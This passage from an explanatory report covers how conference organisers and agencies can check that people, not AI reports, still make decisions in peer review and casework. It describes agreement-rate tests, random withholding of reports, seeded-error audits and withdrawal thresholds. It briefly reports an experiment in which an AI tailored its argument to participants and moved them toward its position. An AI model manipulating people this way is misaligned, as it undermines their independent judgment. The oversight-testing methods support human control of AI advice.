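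The main drawback is the time this takes the area chair. An area chair with 14 papers and four reviews of each has 56 reviews to check, which takes 14 hours at 15 minutes per review. Checking only the 21% that a detector flagged would take about three hours, but it would miss careless reviews that people wrote themselves.

Complaints from authors can help, and ICLR invited authors to confidentially send area chairs evidence of false claims. But Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) asks why authors would report an AI review that praises their paper. Area chairs should also check a sample of favourable reviews, because unsupported praise can get a weak paper accepted.

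Checking a review's quality also can't enforce rules on AI use. An accurate AI-written review might easily pass even if the reviewer had uploaded a confidential paper to a chatbot or the authors had required a review without AI. A conference that offers authors reviews without AI needs a way to detect violations, and ICML's markers are much better evidence of a violation than a classifier's score.

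### A proportionate response

When a review looks doubtful, the area chair should deal with its effect on the paper before anyone considers punishing the reviewer:

1. **Ask the reviewer to defend the claims.** The area chair might write, "You say the comparison with the strongest method is missing. Did you see the table in Appendix C?" This doesn't accuse anyone of using AI, so the area chair can ask it about any doubtful review. A reviewer could get the answer from a chatbot too, but the area chair can still compare it with the paper.
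2. **Discount the review.** If the reviewer doesn't reply or can't support an objection, the area chair should disregard it, along with any part of the score that rests on it. Other objections can still count if the area chair has confirmed them.
3. **Replace the review.** If too little of it survives, the paper needs another reviewer. When time is short, the area chair can ask an existing reviewer to examine the one point that might decide the outcome.
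4. **Sanction the reviewer.** This requires evidence of a broken rule, deliberate concealment or repeated carelessness. A classifier's score isn't enough.

A marker match like ICML's justifies removing the review immediately, since the conference promised the authors a review without AI. But the reviewer should see the evidence and have a chance to reply before any further penalty, and someone other than the area chair who raised the problem should decide. A warning may be enough for a first offence that did little damage. Removal from the reviewer pool suits repeated carelessness, and a temporary ban on submitting is appropriate for deliberate deception. Rejecting a paper the reviewer currently has under submission should be the last resort, because it's the penalty most likely to harm coauthors who never saw the review.

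## Testing whether people still make the decisions

To find out whether people still make the decisions, an organiser has to measure the AI report's influence, meaning how much the decisions would change if the report were different or missing. Catching everyone who breaks the rules on AI is not enough, because a caseworker can open the file, spend a reasonable amount of time on it and sign clear reasons, but have taken all of them from the AI report.

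### Why asking people isn't enough

The simplest test is to ask people whether AI changed their minds. When AAAI did this, 13.8% of its committee respondents said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. An experiment on product ratings shows that such answers can be unreliable. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 Americans rated four products after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews themselves, and a third time after reading whichever of the two they hadn't seen. Comparing the ratings showed how much each source had changed their opinions. The AI summaries shifted opinions, especially when participants read them before the reviews. Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

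Peer reviewers may also misjudge the effects of using LLMs. Of the ICML reviewers who used one, 57.2% told Kim and colleagues that it had increased their confidence in their evaluations. But when ICML randomly assigned reviewers to a rule that permitted LLM use or one that banned it, the two groups' average confidence about the same papers differed by only 0.004 on a five-point scale. Some reviewers under the ban used LLMs anyway, so the trial could have missed a real increase in confidence, but probably not one as widespread as the survey suggests.

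People can also notice an AI's influence without resisting it. In an experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Eder, 2026), participants recognised that an AI had tailored its argument to them and still moved towards its position. Those who considered themselves more expert reported greater moral trust in the AI but moved less, so a survey about trust would have been a poor guide to whom the AI influenced.

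The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes an anonymous survey about whether AI reviews at a language-processing conference are useful and accurate. The results could help organisers improve the reviews but won't show whether the reviews changed any decisions.

### How often the person and the AI agree

An organiser can count how often decisions match the AI's recommendation without questioning anyone. If the AI report contains no recommendation, the organiser can get one from the same model and keep it out of the file.

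Suppose an officer gets 85% of yes-or-no cases right and the AI gets 80% right. If their mistakes are independent, the calculation used earlier for the benefits officer gives

P(agree) = (0.85 × 0.80) + (0.15 × 0.20) = 0.71

If the officer's decisions match the AI's 95% of the time, the organiser should find out why. The same hard cases may mislead them both. 95% is the highest agreement they can reach without a change in either's accuracy, and it requires the AI to be wrong in every case the officer gets wrong. The officer may instead be deferring to the AI. An officer who followed the AI in 83% of cases and judged the rest independently would also agree with it about 95% of the time, but the officer's accuracy would fall from 85% to about 81%.

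Detecting that drop reliably would take more than a thousand cases with known answers. A much easier test is to give some of the same cases to equally good officers who haven't seen the AI report. If they also match the AI about 95% of the time, the cases explain the agreement. If they match it about 71% of the time, the officers who see the report are probably deferring to it. A few dozen cases are usually enough to tell 95% from 71%.

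Agreement rates measure only outcomes, though, and an area chair who would have rejected a paper anyway can still send the authors a mistaken objection from the AI report. Agreement rates also miss people who, without AI advice, would have admitted they didn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice only to 7%. An agency could therefore count how often officers ask for more evidence, and investigate if those requests nearly stop after officers start receiving AI reports.

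### Judgments before and after the report

If reviewers record a provisional judgment before opening the AI report, as recommended earlier, the organiser can count how many judgments change. But people also change their minds when they look at a case again, so the organiser can ask reviewers to reconsider some cases without an AI report for comparison.

Suppose reviewers change 30 of 200 outcomes after reading an AI report, and 10 of 200 after a second look without the report. The report then accounts for roughly 20 of the 30 changes. The organiser should also check whether the changes are improvements, since this much influence is justified if the report corrected 20 mistakes.

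When the judgment is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final judgment − first judgment) / (AI's figure − first judgment)

If an insurance assessor first values a repair at $4,000, sees the AI's figure of $6,000 and settles on $5,500, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the assessor ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure. An average near 1 across hundreds of claims would suggest that the assessors are copying the AI, unless their first figures were careless because they knew they would see the AI's.

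Before-and-after tests can't detect the influence of AI that someone consulted before recording a first judgment. The experiments on order were inconclusive, so recording that judgment is more useful for measuring AI's influence than for reducing it.

### Withholding reports at random

A stronger test is to randomly withhold the AI report from some cases and compare the decisions. Because the selection is random, any other differences between the two groups should be due to chance. Cases without a report still get the full human process. This seems fair while nobody knows whether the reports improve decisions, although the organiser should announce the test in advance.

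The main difficulty is the number of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 25% to 28%, at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 0.03² ≈ 3,400

in each group. ICLR makes enough decisions in a year to do this, but a journal with 500 submissions a year would need more than 13 years. Smaller organisations could pool their results or look for larger effects, such as how often a decision letter contains an objection that also appears in the AI report. They would generate reports for both groups but show them in only one.

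Acceptance rates can stay similar even when different papers get in. To detect such changes, a conference could send some papers to two committees, only one of which sees the AI report, and other papers to two committees that both work without it. It would then check whether committees disagree more often in the first group. Detecting a rise from 23.0%, the disagreement rate at NeurIPS in 2021, to 28% would take about 1,200 papers in each group, more than NeurIPS duplicated in its whole experiment.

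### What ICML found and what NeurIPS is testing

ICML's trial is the largest randomised comparison so far, although it varied the rule on using LLMs rather than whether an AI report was supplied. The acceptance rate was half a percentage point higher for the papers ICML moved to the ban on LLMs (95% confidence interval about −1.7 to 2.7 points). Because ICML moved only 1,686 papers, the trial was unlikely to detect a difference smaller than about 3 points.

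Kim and colleagues also randomised 1,920 reviewers who would accept either rule, then compared reviews of 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group. This test is more sensitive because both groups judged the same papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 on the six-point scale, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Reviews under the permissive rule were 199 characters longer.

These results are good evidence that ICML's choice of rule hardly affected average scores, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI use itself. In a sample of reviews from the randomised reviewers, Pangram classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule. By that measure, the rule changed how only about 13 in every 100 reviews were written. If AI use affected the scores in those 13 reviews, the effect on the average over all 100 would be only about an eighth as large.

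ICML also used randomisation as a safeguard. Its program chairs promised to compensate if they found systematic differences between the scores under the two rules. Other organisers could copy this, but they should decide in advance how large a difference would require compensation and what the compensation would be.

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment is closer to a test of AI assistance. It randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions:

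- The reviewer works without AI.
- The reviewer can use an LLM built into the review system, with little guidance.
- The reviewer can use the same LLM with more structured guidance.

Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each was written under. The system logs everything reviewers type into the LLM and everything it returns, and replaces names with random codes. Only reviewers who consent take part, and only on papers whose authors also consent. NeurIPS has not yet published results.

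The logs should be especially valuable because researchers can use them to trace an objection from the chat into the review. Comparing the two AI conditions could also show whether guidance changes how people use the tool. But reviewers in the no-AI condition could still open a chatbot in another window, and the published plan doesn't include a comparison of final decisions.

The area chairs' ratings may also be a weak measure of quality, because they may partly reflect a review's length. In ICML's comparison of papers, area chairs rated reviews written under the permissive rule slightly higher, and adjusting for length halved the difference. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier NeurIPS experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. NeurIPS could reduce this problem by having someone check the claims in a sample of reviews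 against the papers.

### What older conference data suggest

Before these trials, researchers had to infer AI's effects from ordinary reviews. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) did this for ICLR 2024 in *The AI Review Lottery*. They used the detector GPTZero and, after allowing for its false positives, estimated that at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews involved AI.

They then took each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review and looked for a similar paper with none. If the first paper had human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8, a possible match would have three human reviews, two with scores of 6 and 5 and a third with any score. Among these, they chose the paper whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content.

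Papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher. For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged from 5 to just under 6, the difference was 4.9 points. A larger difference makes sense there, because one generous review matters most when the others leave the outcome in doubt. But the borderline result was the only significant one among seven score groups, and with a p-value of 0.024, it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing all seven.

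The matching also couldn't rule out that reviewers who used AI were more lenient to begin with, and GPTZero couldn't distinguish reviewers who used AI to polish their own opinion from those who borrowed the AI's. Russo Latona and colleagues calculated that the borderline result could stop being significant if something they hadn't measured made one paper in a pair slightly more likely to get the AI-assisted review (52% against 48%).

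ICML's trial allows a rough check on the size of this effect. In a sample, Pangram found AI involvement in 63.0% of reviews of papers left under the permissive rule and 41.2% of reviews of papers moved to the ban. At about 3.8 reviews per paper, each permissive-rule paper received roughly 0.8 more AI-assisted reviews. If each of those raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, the acceptance rate should have been about 2.6 points higher for permissive-rule papers than for papers moved to the ban. It was 0.5 points lower, and the upper end of the interval was only 1.7 points higher. This doesn't refute the 2024 estimate, because the two detectors differ and the sample was small. But either the effect had shrunk by 2026 or part of that estimate reflected who chose to use AI.

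*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) tested whether AI-assisted reviews are more generous to AI-assisted papers. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers about 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers about 0.63 points higher, a gap of 0.38 points. When Sharma and colleagues compared the two kinds of review on the same papers, the gap fell to 0.10 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

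This seems to be because AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers of any kind, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. An organiser who saw only the first comparison might have tried to keep AI-assisted papers away from AI-assisted reviewers, but those reviewers would still have been lenient towards other weak papers.

Sharma and colleagues' results on meta-reviews are more relevant to who decides. Their detector found substantial AI text in about 49% of ICLR's 2025 meta-reviews. Among papers with similar scores, those with flagged meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. Because this could mean AI was influencing decisions, they also gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide. It accepted 19.1% of them, while ICLR had accepted 46.5%.

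Area chairs who used AI made the same decision as GPT-4o 68.9% of the time, compared with 76.9% for other area chairs, although with so few papers the gap could be due to chance. If they had been copying AI's verdicts, they should have agreed with GPT-4o more often than the others did. Some could still have been copying, since they may have used another model or prompt. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that area chairs had AI write up acceptances and wrote rejections themselves.

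### Putting known errors into AI reports

Unlike these tests, a seeded-error test shows what happens when the AI report is wrong. The organiser puts known mistakes into AI reports and counts how many reach the human decision. The experiments in which radiologists received false advice worked in much the same way.

The organiser should never do this to a live case. One option is to use closed cases, with the names removed, and give them to people who didn't work on them. Another is to copy a live case and have a second person decide the copy, while the real case goes ahead with an unaltered report. The decision on the copy has no effect on anyone. The test would work like this:

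1. Choose cases whose facts are well established, and tell staff that some of their files over the coming months will be tests.
2. Alter one thing in each AI report. It might claim that a comparison is missing when it is in the appendix, or leave out a medical letter that supports the claimant.
3. Give each altered report to one person and the unaltered report on the same case to another, with the usual time and workload.
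4. Record whether the mistake appears in the outcome or the stated reasons.
5. Tell the participants afterwards what they missed, and keep the results out of their appraisals.

The unaltered reports provide a baseline, because people also make the same mistakes on their own. If an error appears in 30% of decisions made with the altered report and 5% of those made with the unaltered one, the altered report accounts for about 25 of the 30 percentage points.

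Suppose 12 of 40 seeded errors reach the decision. That is 30%, but 40 cases leave a good deal of uncertainty. The Wilson formula, which works better than the usual one for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.30, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%. If none of the 40 errors got through, the true rate could still be as high as 9%. The formula also assumes that each error is in a separate case handled by a different person. If four officers each handle ten of the cases, one careless officer can account for most of the errors that get through, and the real uncertainty is greater.

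Whether 30% is tolerable depends on how often the AI makes serious mistakes. If 10% of real reports contain one, about 3% of decisions, or 300 in 10,000, would include such a mistake. The number would be about 180 at the low end of the interval and 450 at the high end. An organiser should also report false objections and omissions separately, because staff may be much better at catching one than the other.

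People won't catch every error. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. A planted error that nobody could reasonably notice is therefore a poor test of whether the person is still making the decision. The organiser should include only errors that someone could find by reading the case in the time available.

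### Whether the person and the AI do better together

A person who is clearly making the decisions may still not be improving them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it.

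But in the 171 results that also included the AI by itself, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

An earlier review by the same researchers, published in 2024, helps explain the pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the person and AI together did better than the person alone when the person was stronger (0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while people and AI creating content together did better than either alone. The 2024 review mostly covered older classification software, but the newer one covers only generative AI and still found a loss.

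The new result has weaknesses. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and coding the studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied greatly between experiments. Comparing the combination with the better of two measured results is slightly unfair, because the better result will sometimes be better only by luck.

An institution can test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. This comparison works only for judgments whose answers can be checked. If the AI alone does best at finding arithmetic mistakes in claims, the claims officer should probably stop redoing the arithmetic. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the finding was exploratory.

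There is much less evidence on whether people lose the skills they would need to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Kim and colleagues cite some studies in which AI reduced opportunities to develop expertise and others in which it helped people learn. They conclude that the effects on peer review aren't well understood.

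An agency can monitor officers' unaided accuracy by having them decide some cases without AI every year. To detect a fall from 85% to 80%, it would need about 900 cases in each year it compares, so it would have to pool results across the whole staff. The cases should be similar in difficulty from year to year. If possible, the agency should also include officers who rarely use the AI report as a comparison, because a change in the law could make everyone less accurate. New staff need separate attention because those who have always had an AI report have no earlier unaided performance to compare with.

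### When to act, and when to withdraw the report

Organisers should agree on warning signs, and how to respond to them, before anyone uses the AI reports. Otherwise a manager who depends on the time saved will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The figures below are suggestions, since no established thresholds exist.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions match the AI far more often than those of people who haven't seen its report | Deference | Require a provisional judgment first, then repeat the comparison |
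| People adopt nearly every AI point without opening the file | Nominal sign-off | Cut workloads and have a second person decide a sample afresh |
| Review times are too short for reading the file, as at Cigna | Nominal sign-off | Stop issuing the decisions as human ones and reopen the harmful ones |
| Requests for more evidence nearly stop | False certainty | Audit recent cases for missing documents |
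| Outcomes differ between cases with and without a report | Influence that may be good or bad | Check which group has more errors, and pause the report if nobody can tell |
| More than 10% of seeded errors reach decisions | People aren't catching the AI's mistakes | Withdraw the report if the whole interval is above 10%; otherwise test more cases |
| Unaided accuracy falls | Loss of skill | Give staff regular cases without AI, and feedback on them |

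By this standard, the organiser would withdraw the report after 12 errors out of 40, because even the bottom of the interval is 18%. Six out of 40 would give an interval of about 7% to 29%, so the organiser should test more cases before deciding. If a seeded error could lead to an eviction or a refusal of urgent treatment, the organiser might reasonably suspend the report during the extra testing.

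Someone who isn't responsible for how fast cases are processed should have the authority to withdraw the report. After a withdrawal, staff finish open cases without the report, and the institution reviews past decisions that relied on the same kind of claim. The report can return once the organiser has changed something, such as the model, the instructions or the time staff have, and a new test with different seeded errors has gone well.

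An institution can keep people as the final decision-makers only if it can still run without the AI. If Nevada cut its staff because unemployment appeals took five minutes each with AI, and then had to go back to three hours each, every case would take a referee 36 times as long as planned. An agency should therefore keep enough trained people to handle at least its most serious cases without AI, and count their salaries as part of the AI's cost.
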